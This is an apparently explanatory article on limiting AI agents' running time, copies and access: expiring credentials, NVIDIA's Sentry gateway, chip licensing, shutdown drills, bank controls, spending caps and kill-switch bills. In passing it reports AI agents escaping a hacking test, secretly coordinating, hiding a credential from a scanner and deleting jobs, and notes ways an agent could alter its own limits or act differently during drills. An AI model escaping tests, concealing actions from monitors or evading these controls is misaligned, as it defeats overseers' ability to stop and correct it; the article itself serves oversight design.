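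Operators can shorten this delay by issuing credentials that last, say, five minutes and renewing them only while the agent is within its limits. To stop the agent, the operator doesn't renew its credential. An agent that takes 60 actions an hour could then take at most five more. A fleet of 50 copies running for two hours would need 50 × 24 = 1,200 credentials, which a computer can easily issue. But if the issuing system fails for more than five minutes, every copy loses its access, including those doing urgent work.

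In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity". He would also give each agent an identity separate from that of the person who started it. The agent that deleted 200 jobs at Anthropic was using Malhotra's own access key, so revoking the key to stop the agent would also have locked him out when he needed to repair the damage.

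A company can revoke an agent's access quickly if it has prepared to. NVIDIA says its partner ServiceNow can do this across software and hardware within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). Revocation may take longer at companies with older systems, where credentials can be scattered through programs that nobody has touched for years. SANS, an organisation that trains computer security staff, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

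If each copy of an agent has its own credential, the issuer can count the copies. It depends on the services that accept the credentials to report what the copies do with their access and to check each credential's end time. An agent whose credential is withdrawn can still compute, read public web pages and finish whatever it was doing on its own machine, so something else has to stop the program.

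### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider rents out computers and can switch them off, whatever the model or harness is doing. Because it bills by time, its usage records show which customer started a machine, when, and how long it ran. If the provider also hosts the model, it can count sessions and tokens. If it only rents out the machine, it can see that the processor is busy but may not be able to tell whether it is running 200 agents or a weather forecast.

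The records can still set an upper bound on the number of copies. If a customer rents ten machines and each has room for at most 200 copies, the customer is running no more than 2,000 on them. The bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on anything the customer reports.

A limit per customer also requires knowing who the customer is. Before renting out large amounts of computing power, a provider can verify the customer's identity and ask who controls the company, much as a bank does before it opens an account. Otherwise two departments of one company might hold separate accounts, and the provider would apply a cap of 50 to each. These checks show who is responsible for a fleet, but not what its agents are doing.

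Agent identifiers would fill part of this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that connect an action to the agent that took it and to that agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to the numbers an operating system gives running programs so that it can restrict one without shutting down the computer. An identifier could also link helpers to the agent that started them, as Malhotra's labels do within one cluster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies, along with a log of every handover between agents.

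Enforcing a copy cap and a time limit would require an identifier that includes the copy's number, the family it belongs to and the time when it must stop. The issuer would also need to sign the identifier digitally so that another company could check that the details were genuine. A network address is a poor substitute because many agents may share one.

A service that deals only with agents could refuse any without an identifier, but a public website can't easily do this because its visitors include people and ordinary programs, which have no identifiers. An identifier may also help an attacker single out an agent or its user. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether identifier systems would work at scale. They are still mostly proposals, whereas billing records and expiring credentials are already in everyday use.

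### NVIDIA's Sentry

A harness usually runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that took over the computer might be able to change its own limits. Sentry, which NVIDIA launched in September 2026, moves part of the enforcement onto separate hardware. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent runs on one processor and Sentry on another, a BlueField-4 unit that handles network traffic and sits on the only path between the agent and its model.

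Each request from the agent to the model passes through Sentry, which decrypts it, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows or blocks it. Sentry can also read the memory of the agent's computing environment to check for altered programs. A second set of AI models looks for signs that the agent's behaviour is changing. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can cut the agent off within milliseconds of detecting a violation. It also keeps a record that reveals any later tampering.

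The position is well chosen because an agent has to call its model repeatedly to decide what to do next. Blocking those calls stops it from planning, even if it controls everything else on its machine. A gateway there could also count requests and enforce a deadline, although NVIDIA presents Sentry mainly as a way to control access and detect misbehaviour.

The milliseconds measure how quickly Sentry acts after recognising a violation, which is only part of the response delay. If the operator's rules allow an agent to delete jobs, Sentry may pass on the agent's requests to delete all 200. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") notes that the company supplies both the machines and the system that monitors them, and describes whether Sentry can reliably catch everything it should as an open question. The operator therefore has to trust NVIDIA, and outsiders have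 to trust the operator because the operator sets the rules.

Sentry also requires hardware that supports it. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that OpenShell, the related software that isolates agents and controls their access, is open source and can be adapted to other companies' processors. A company with older machines could use OpenShell, but without the separation that makes Sentry hard for an agent to reach.

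### Chips that need permission to run

Sentry monitors the traffic around the AI chips. Researchers have proposed going further, with chips that stop unless someone renews their permission to run, but these designs are at a much earlier stage.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes two ideas from RAND, a US research organisation. One is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a licence to operate. The other, called "fixed set", would restrict a chip's network connections so that nobody could join large numbers of chips into a cluster. A cluster limit would mainly affect the training of large models. It would limit agents less, because each copy needs only enough chips to run one model, and many small clusters can run many copies.

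Licensing chips would limit agents more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which a regulator or treaty body would license each chip to perform a set number of arithmetic operations. The chip would count its operations and shut down, or slow severely, when it reached that number.

But a budget of operations doesn't fix the number of copies or the length of their runs. Suppose a group of chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and has a licence for two hours at full speed, which is 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Using the rule of 2N operations per token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could process

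7.2 × 10¹⁸ / (8.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.9 million tokens.

At 20 tokens a second each, 50 copies would use up the licence in about two and a half hours, while a single copy could run for about five days. Real chips are less efficient than this, but the licence treats the two cases alike. It can cap total computing, but something closer to the agent has to enforce a limit such as "50 copies for two hours".

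In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro sketch a wider set of hardware limits. They imagine chips that run only programs carrying a mathematical proof that they meet certain rules. Such a chip could check an AI program's expiry date against a protected clock and its permitted locations against a built-in GPS unit. These would be hardware versions of ank's limits on time and operating space, though the location rules would restrict where the model runs, not where its actions take effect.

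Their third idea, which they credit to Anthony Aguirre, is a "crypto drip". The chip needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, or digital permits, to keep working. A regulator could issue them to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. Sending fewer tokens would slow the AI system. If the tokens also expired soon after issue, whoever supplied them could shut the system down by withholding the next batch. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape the laboratory.

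Token lifetimes involve the same compromise as credential lifetimes, with more at stake. If tokens last a minute, a regulator can stop a dangerous system within a minute, but a fault in the token supply would just as quickly stop every hospital and power company that relied on the chips. A fault does little harm if tokens last a month, but stopping a system could then take up to a month, which is nearly useless against a fast agent. A designer might want short-lived tokens for large experimental fleets and longer-lived ones for systems that people depend on, but the issuer would then have to know what each chip was being used for.

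### How close are the chip designs?

Checking where a chip is may be the easiest part. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most

d = ct/2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply shows nothing, since the chip may be next door with a poor connection.

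*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, rates software versions of this check as feasible in the near term but says that hardware versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the check may work without replacing existing chips, but that it is unclear whether the chips' keys are safe from physical attack. Methods that rely on GPS or cell tower signals would need chips with an antenna.

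On-chip metering is further off, and the survey concludes that it still requires research and development. One design in the survey seals a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and counts the operations. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each of which checks the licence independently.

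An update to the built-in software of current chips might add a simple form of licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers this very unlikely to stop a state that tries to defeat it, though cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help if inspectors can enter the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about relying on chips at all. It calls the hardware security problems severe and unsolved, and warns that fixing a flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

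A treaty between states that don't trust one another needs hardware protection strong enough to withstand a government's engineers. A company that wants to keep its own repair agents within a time limit needs much less, because it isn't trying to break its own chips. Weaknesses in current hardware are therefore a serious obstacle to a treaty but a smaller one to a company's internal controls, for which Sentry and an ordinary harness may be enough.

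### Fifty copies for two hours

Suppose a software company is allowed to run 50 copies of the repair agent from 2:00 to 4:00 a.m. It rents its machines from provider A. Later, one copy needs a helper on a type of machine that only provider B has. To enforce the limits, the company runs a controller that neither the agents nor their helpers can change. The controller allots places, issues each copy a signed identifier and renews its credentials every five minutes.

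At 2:00 the controller fills all 50 places. At 2:35 one copy finishes, freeing its place. At 2:40 another copy asks for the helper. The controller reserves the free place before asking provider B to start the helper, which brings the total back to 50. If every place had been taken, the helper would have had to wait.

The helper's identifier has to list its stopping time as 4:00. If it listed a limit of "two hours" instead, provider B would start counting at 2:40 and let the helper run until 4:40.

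| Time | Event | Copies A sees | Copies B sees | Controller's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The fleet starts | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2:35 | One copy finishes | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| 2:40 | The helper starts | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 3:20 | The connection to B fails | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 3:25 | The helper's last credential has expired | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| 4:00 | The limit ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the connection fails at 3:20, the controller can't detect whether the helper is still running. If it started a replacement immediately, there might be 51 copies. So it keeps the helper's place occupied until the helper's last credential has expired, plus a short margin in case the two companies' clocks differ. If nobody renews the credential, Provider B must shut the helper down, not merely refuse it access. The company loses up to five minutes of the helper's work, which is a small sacrifice for knowing the total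 number of copies.

From 3:48, the harness does not start any 12-minute database change. At 4:00 it stops calling the model, and all credentials expire by then. The copies' unfinished edits stay on separate branches and affect nobody until a person reviews them. The controller then queries both providers for every machine, scheduled job and account with the fleet's label, and shuts down whatever it finds. It can close the record once both queries return no results. The fleet has used at most 50 × 2 = 100 agent-hours.

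Existing technology is enough for all of this, but provider B has to accept the label, the deadline and the duty to report, and the company has to set up its controller honestly. A regulator would need records from both providers to verify the total.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run. When people run a model on their own computer, no cloud provider keeps records, and they choose the harness. Once many people have a file, its developer can't recall it or count the copies. Tegmark and Omohundro describe how one of Meta's models spread across the internet within a week of the company offering it to researchers.

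Owners who want limits can still have them, since Agentic Workflows and OpenShell are both open source. Limits are harder to enforce on owners who don't want them. Chip licences could in principle cover these owners too, but their existing chips would need replacing or updating, and current hardware poorly supports the kind of protection those updates would provide.

The size of a private computer limits how many copies of an agent it can run. One powerful machine might run a handful, while thousands would need something like a data centre, which is harder to overlook. Hardware doesn't limit running time in the same way, since a single copy can run continuously all year.

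The remaining controls are on the systems the agent tries to use. A bank or a code-hosting site can demand a credential, limit the number of requests it accepts and hold unusual ones for review, whatever model is sending them. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal off-switch would be nearly impossible to build today, and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. This protects companies that do so, but it doesn't provide the count of the world's agents that a cap like ank's would need.

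### When each provider sees part of a fleet

A customer can exceed a limit on copies by dividing a fleet among several providers, even if each provider enforces its own limit. If five providers each allow 50 copies, the customer can run 250 without any provider seeing more than 50. The security company Irregular says in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that evidence of a cyberattack by AI agents may likewise be spread over so many companies that no single provider can detect it from its own logs. It concludes that companies and governments need to share more information about unusual patterns.

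One solution is to divide the allowance in advance, so that each of the five providers accepts at most ten copies. The providers then don't have to communicate while the agents run, and the total can't exceed 50. But if the customer needs 30 copies at one provider and none at the others, it can run only ten.

A shared counter is more flexible. Each provider would report when a copy starts and stops and which family it belongs to, and would request a place before accepting another. Providers wouldn't need to report what the agents were working on, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets, although even the size and timing of a fleet may interest a competitor. Somebody has to run the counter, and the providers have to agree on what to do when it fails. If they stop accepting new copies, a fault interrupts their business, but if they carry on, the cap goes unenforced until the counter is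 working again.

Both solutions depend on providers being able to tell which fleets are related. A customer that wants to comply can label its own fleet. If a customer doesn't want to comply, providers would have to rely on customer checks and shared investigations, which are slower and less certain than a counter.

### Testing the stop

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to test whether an organisation can stop its agents. The organisation orders them to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will stop.

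The drill has to test the agents as a team. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated when each was supposed to be working alone, and a test of one agent would not have revealed this. A team may also leave work in places that no single agent would, such as a queue of messages waiting for whichever copy starts next.

For the fleet of 50, the company could run a drill on a test copy of its systems. Staff would start the agents on realistic jobs, let one of them create a helper at provider B, and order them all to stop at an unannounced moment, preferably during a database change. They would measure how long the last agent took to stop and how many actions the fleet took before then. They would also try the old credentials to check that services refused them, search for leftover programs, and check whether the database was still usable. A second drill could leave the harness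 running and withdraw only the credentials, to see how much protection remained if one layer failed.

A recurring question in drills would be who may order a shutdown. US legislators have proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but when a company uses an agent inside another firm's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should give the order. Someone must also be available to respond at any hour. SANS asks whether anyone would get an alert within the hour if something went wrong on a Saturday, and a drill at three in the morning would test whether staff respond as well as whether the software works.

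Twenty successful drills in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, so a clean record is limited evidence that the stop is reliable. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, such as a forgotten account or a helper with no deadline. They are also less affected by an agent's ability to recognise a test. If the stop works by switching off the agent's access to its model, knowing that it is in a drill gives the agent no extra power to prevent the stop. The agent might still behave differently beforehand, for instance by starting fewer helpers, so the company should also compare the drill with its records from ordinary nights.

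## Who uses such limits today, and what do they cost?

Some US banks now limit how long their AI agents can work, and many companies cap what their staff can spend on AI. Lawmakers have so far focused on making sure someone can switch a system off.

### Banks after the July attack

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks are tightening control over agents they built. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July, several banks set up teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. No bank had yet had such an incident.

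One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that banks are limiting how long agents can keep working. The same story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, describes a second limit, on how much work an agent can do, meant to reduce the cost and the damage if the agent goes wrong. Reuters gives no figure for either limit and names no bank that uses one. It also doesn't define "work", which matters because a cap on payments would restrain an agent quite differently from a cap on tokens.

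| What banks are doing | Reuters' sources for it |
|---|---|
| Limiting how long agents work | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent does | 1 |
| Testing backups in case they have to shut an agent down | 1 |
| Restricting agents' credentials and isolating test systems | 2 |
| Limiting what agents can access | 4 |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent | 4 |

The evidence is much better for limits on where agents may run than for limits on how long. Reuters reports no cap on how many copies of an agent may run or how fast it may act, but the banks want their kill switches to identify the processes an agent has created, which would help them find any that are still running.

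Banks have an advantage here because they already control which employees can use which systems, and they are extending those controls to agents. They are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, as Malhotra's cleanup agent did at Anthropic. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who once worked for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing didn't reveal. That is a good reason to have a time limit as well as tests.

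### Caps that save money

Spending caps are more common and better documented. Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that in October Apple cut the amount some engineers can spend on AI models from $300 a day to $200, and may go as low as $100. Many groups outside engineering have a cap of $100, which Apple has considered reducing to $25 for some teams. Apple sets these caps in dollars, although people often call them token limits, and senior managers can grant exemptions. Apple is trying to reduce costs. Uber had a similar reason for capping spending at $1,500 a month per employee after it used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*.

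These caps are far too loose to have the same effect as the token budgets that AISI varied in its hacking tests. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, even $25 a day would buy 125 million tokens, more than AISI allowed for each attempt to take over The Last Ones. Newer models may cost more per token, but an engineer with $200 a day could still pay for a very long run.

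A cap on spending can also encourage longer runs. Apple has told some teams to use cheaper models, or models that run on their own devices. If a cheaper model costs a fifth as much per token, the same budget buys five times as many tokens. A model on an employee's own computer has no charge per token, so the cap doesn't limit its use.

A spending cap still limits some accidents. The agents that ran up a $47,000 bill in eleven days would have spent at most $2,200 under a shared cap of $200 a day. But they would have started spending again each day until somebody noticed.

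Some companies use spending caps to make sure somebody notices when an employee uses a lot of AI. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes PMG, a media agency with a daily limit of $50 per person. Employees who reach the limit more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using a different model. At Brainlabs, another agency, people who reach their limit show their work to the head of their department, who raises it if the work is good. This is close to an autonomy limit, but it counts money instead of actions. The department head judges whether the work justifies its cost, so the review could miss an agent that produced excellent work while using access it shouldn't have.

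### What US lawmakers have proposed

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

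The bill sets no standing limit on how long, where, how fast or in how many copies agents may run. It does tell the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is a credible risk. A company might slow its model's output, give it less computing power or disable one of its abilities. Slower output would make most agents act more slowly, and less computing power would limit how many copies could run at full speed.

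The Secretary could also order a company to act, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Under the bill, these incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include interfering with a lawful shutdown and concealing an action from a monitoring system, even if no one is harmed. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), makes this power sound more preventive by describing orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

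It is doubtful whether the July attack would qualify, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The case of OpenAI's long-running model, which hid a credential from a scanner during ordinary work, fits the definition better. Even then, the bill might not apply if the company used the model only internally.

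A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology for the smallest company the bill covers. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

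WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several other proposals from that summer. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would ask the US standards institute to develop ways to discover, track and control agents. This would help with counting copies, which a cap requires, though the act would not set a cap itself.

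### Europe and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The requirement doesn't set a maximum running time or number of copies, and the repair agent would probably not count as high-risk. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, developers should assess dangers such as loss of control and choose suitable safeguards. They could choose any of the four limits, but the code doesn't set figures for them.

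Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI comes closest to limiting agents in normal operation. It advises organisations to restrict the tools and data an agent can use and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. This would limit the agent's operating space, but each organisation decides the details. The 2026 Singapore Consensus only sets research priorities and is not binding.

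| Rule or proposal | Limits in normal operation | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | None; slowing a model is a response to a risk | Required of the largest companies |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | None reported | Required for advanced models |
| EU AI Act | No cap on any of the four | Required for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | Developers choose their own safeguards | No single method prescribed |
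| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Advice to restrict tools and data | Advice on when a person must approve |
| Singapore Consensus | None | Research priorities only |

Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer a stop button. A two-hour limit might suit the repair agent but ruin a week-long research job, while both can have a stop button. But a stop button does nothing until somebody decides to press it. OpenAI learned of the July attack about a week after it began, so a legal duty to have a stop button would not have helped during that week.

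### Eight hours of checking for every hour of work

Frequent stops take up a lot of people's time. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each must stop every two hours for a ten-minute check. If N is the number of agents, m the length of a check in hours and T the working time between checks, the reviewing needed for each hour the fleet works is

N × m / T = 100 × (1/6) / 2 ≈ 8.3 hours.

The company would therefore need at least nine reviewers on duty, with hardly any time for breaks. If the agents worked 24 hours a day, the checks would take 200 hours of reviewers' time daily, or 25 eight-hour shifts.

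Start times also affect how long agents wait for review. If all 100 agents started at 2:00 a.m., they would all stop at 4:00, and nine reviewers would need until 6:00 to check them. Starting one agent every 72 seconds would avoid the queue. Each agent would still lose ten minutes out of every 130, or nearly 8% of its time, to the check itself. Letting agents work during the check would avoid that loss, but an agent might then repeat a mistake before the reviewer had finished reading about it.

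Ten minutes is also a short time for a review. An agent that takes 60 actions an hour will have taken 120 when it stops after two hours, which leaves the reviewer five seconds for each. If one of the 120 was bad, a reviewer who carefully checked ten at random would have a 92% chance of missing it. Software that picks out the riskiest actions for review would improve those odds, if it identified them correctly.

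If a reviewer costs the company $60 an hour, each check costs $10, or $5 for every hour an agent works. That is more than sixty times what Anthropic charges for an hour of running time, although tokens usually cost much more than the running time does. Whether $10 is too much depends on what a check prevents. Let p be the chance that a two-hour stretch contains a serious mistake, c the chance that the reviewer catches it in time, and L the loss this would avoid. The check pays for itself if

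p × c × L > $10.

If one stretch in a thousand contains such a mistake and reviewers catch half of them, L has to be more than $20,000. An agent that handles payments for a bank could easily lose that much, while one that sorts photographs probably couldn't. The same two-hour rule would therefore be worth its cost to one company but not to another, which is a good argument against a single legal limit for all agents.

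### Work that takes longer

Short runs also waste some of the agents' time. If an agent needs 15 minutes to reread the code at the start of each run, it loses about 3% of an eight-hour run, 12.5% of a two-hour run and a quarter of a one-hour run. A handover note from the previous run would reduce the loss but weaken the limit.

A copy cap mainly causes delay, which hardly matters for routine tidying of old code but matters a great deal when the job is to fix a weakness that attackers already know about. Reuters notes that banks are struggling to keep up with newly discovered flaws in their software because AI tools have made flaws much easier to find. A strict cap on repair agents could cost a bank money and also leave it exposed for longer.

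One of Reuters' sources said the July attack had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models, so they may be missing out on some useful work. The limits aren't to blame for this, and banks might adopt new models sooner if they trusted their limits more.

### When the agent stops and the bank doesn't

Some work can't wait for an agent to restart. If a bank shuts down its fraud-detection agent, it has to let payments through without that check or hold them until someone else can do it. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments an hour and one in a thousand is fraudulent. An hour without the agent would mean letting 100 fraudulent payments through without that check or delaying 99,900 legitimate ones.

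This is why banks are testing backups for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. A backup might be an older program or a team of employees, and either costs money even if the bank never needs it. Employees also lose practice at work that an agent normally does, so the bank has to keep training them.

The same problem is larger when a developer shuts down a model that thousands of companies use. A hospital could lose a service because an agent at a bank misbehaved. The House bill would partly address this by requiring developers to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, and by directing the Secretary to consider moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version won't help if it has the same flaw, so companies that depend on a model might need a backup from another developer.

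Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, doubts that the government could use such a bill quickly enough to deal with most intrusions. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that a legal standard can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet it and then stop competing to be safer. This risk may be greater for numerical caps than for stop buttons. If the law allowed eight-hour runs, a company that had capped its runs at two hours might see no reason to keep that limit.

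Reason also reports the criticism that the House bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the drafting had begun before the public knew of OpenAI's role in it. The draft is dated 13 July, and according to IT Brew, OpenAI disclosed the incident two days before the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July.

### Can limited agents do enough?

Some evidence suggests that limited agents can do most of what people want, which would make these costs matter less. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the token budget on software tasks, the success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Some Apple employees say few of their colleagues were using the full $300 a day. At Roast, a marketing agency that has capped tokens since March, the limit stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software may do better.

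Larger jobs can often be divided among several limited agents. To process a loan, one agent could extract figures from the applicant's documents, another compare them with the bank's records, and a third draft a decision for an employee to approve. Each would need only a few minutes and access to a small part of the bank's systems, and none would need to start helpers, because a fixed program would pass the work along. This arrangement resembles Drexler's bounded services and, like them, stays bounded only as long as the program connecting the agents does.

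Dividing work this way suits jobs whose steps people already understand. It suits research much less, because an agent may have to try hundreds of approaches before it discovers what the steps are. The tasks that most need long, open-ended runs include some of the most valuable and, judging by AISI's hacking tests, some of the most dangerous.

### The company that refuses

A critic can accept all of this and still object that somebody will build agents without limits. Companies that limit their agents would then lose customers to those that don't, and the world would be no safer.

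The objection is weak for ordinary accidents. A bank that limits its own agents protects its own records, whatever its competitors do, and it may gain an advantage if a rival's agent deletes something important. Customers also care about reliability, and after July the banks became more cautious in response to the news of an uncontrolled agent.

It is much stronger for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance a year of causing one, the chance that at least one of them did so in a given year would be 9.6%. If nine of them adopted limits that cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total would fall to 1.9%, and the developer that refused would account for more than half of that. But if customers then left the nine for the tenth, and it expanded so quickly that its risk rose to 5%, the total would be 5.9%, and just over half of the benefit would be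 gone. If the tenth developer's risk rose above about 9%, the total would be higher than before the limits.

So a lot depends on how many customers would switch. Few would switch to gain 0.3 of a percentage point on routine software work. A government that wants a better hacking agent, or a company racing to make a discovery, has a much stronger reason to want long runs and many copies. Limits are therefore easier to keep where they barely affect performance than where a rival could gain a lot by abandoning them.

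A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the incentive to switch. Acting together has some support. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow development, but President Trump dismissed the idea. A national law would also leave out foreign developers, and an international one would need verification that current chips can't provide.

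Even without a treaty, companies can put pressure on a developer that refuses to limit its agents, because those agents need access to other people's systems. US banks already block outside agents from operating in customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients. If banks and other large services admitted only agents with an enforceable time limit and a known operator, other agents would be less useful to their customers, though they could still try to break in.
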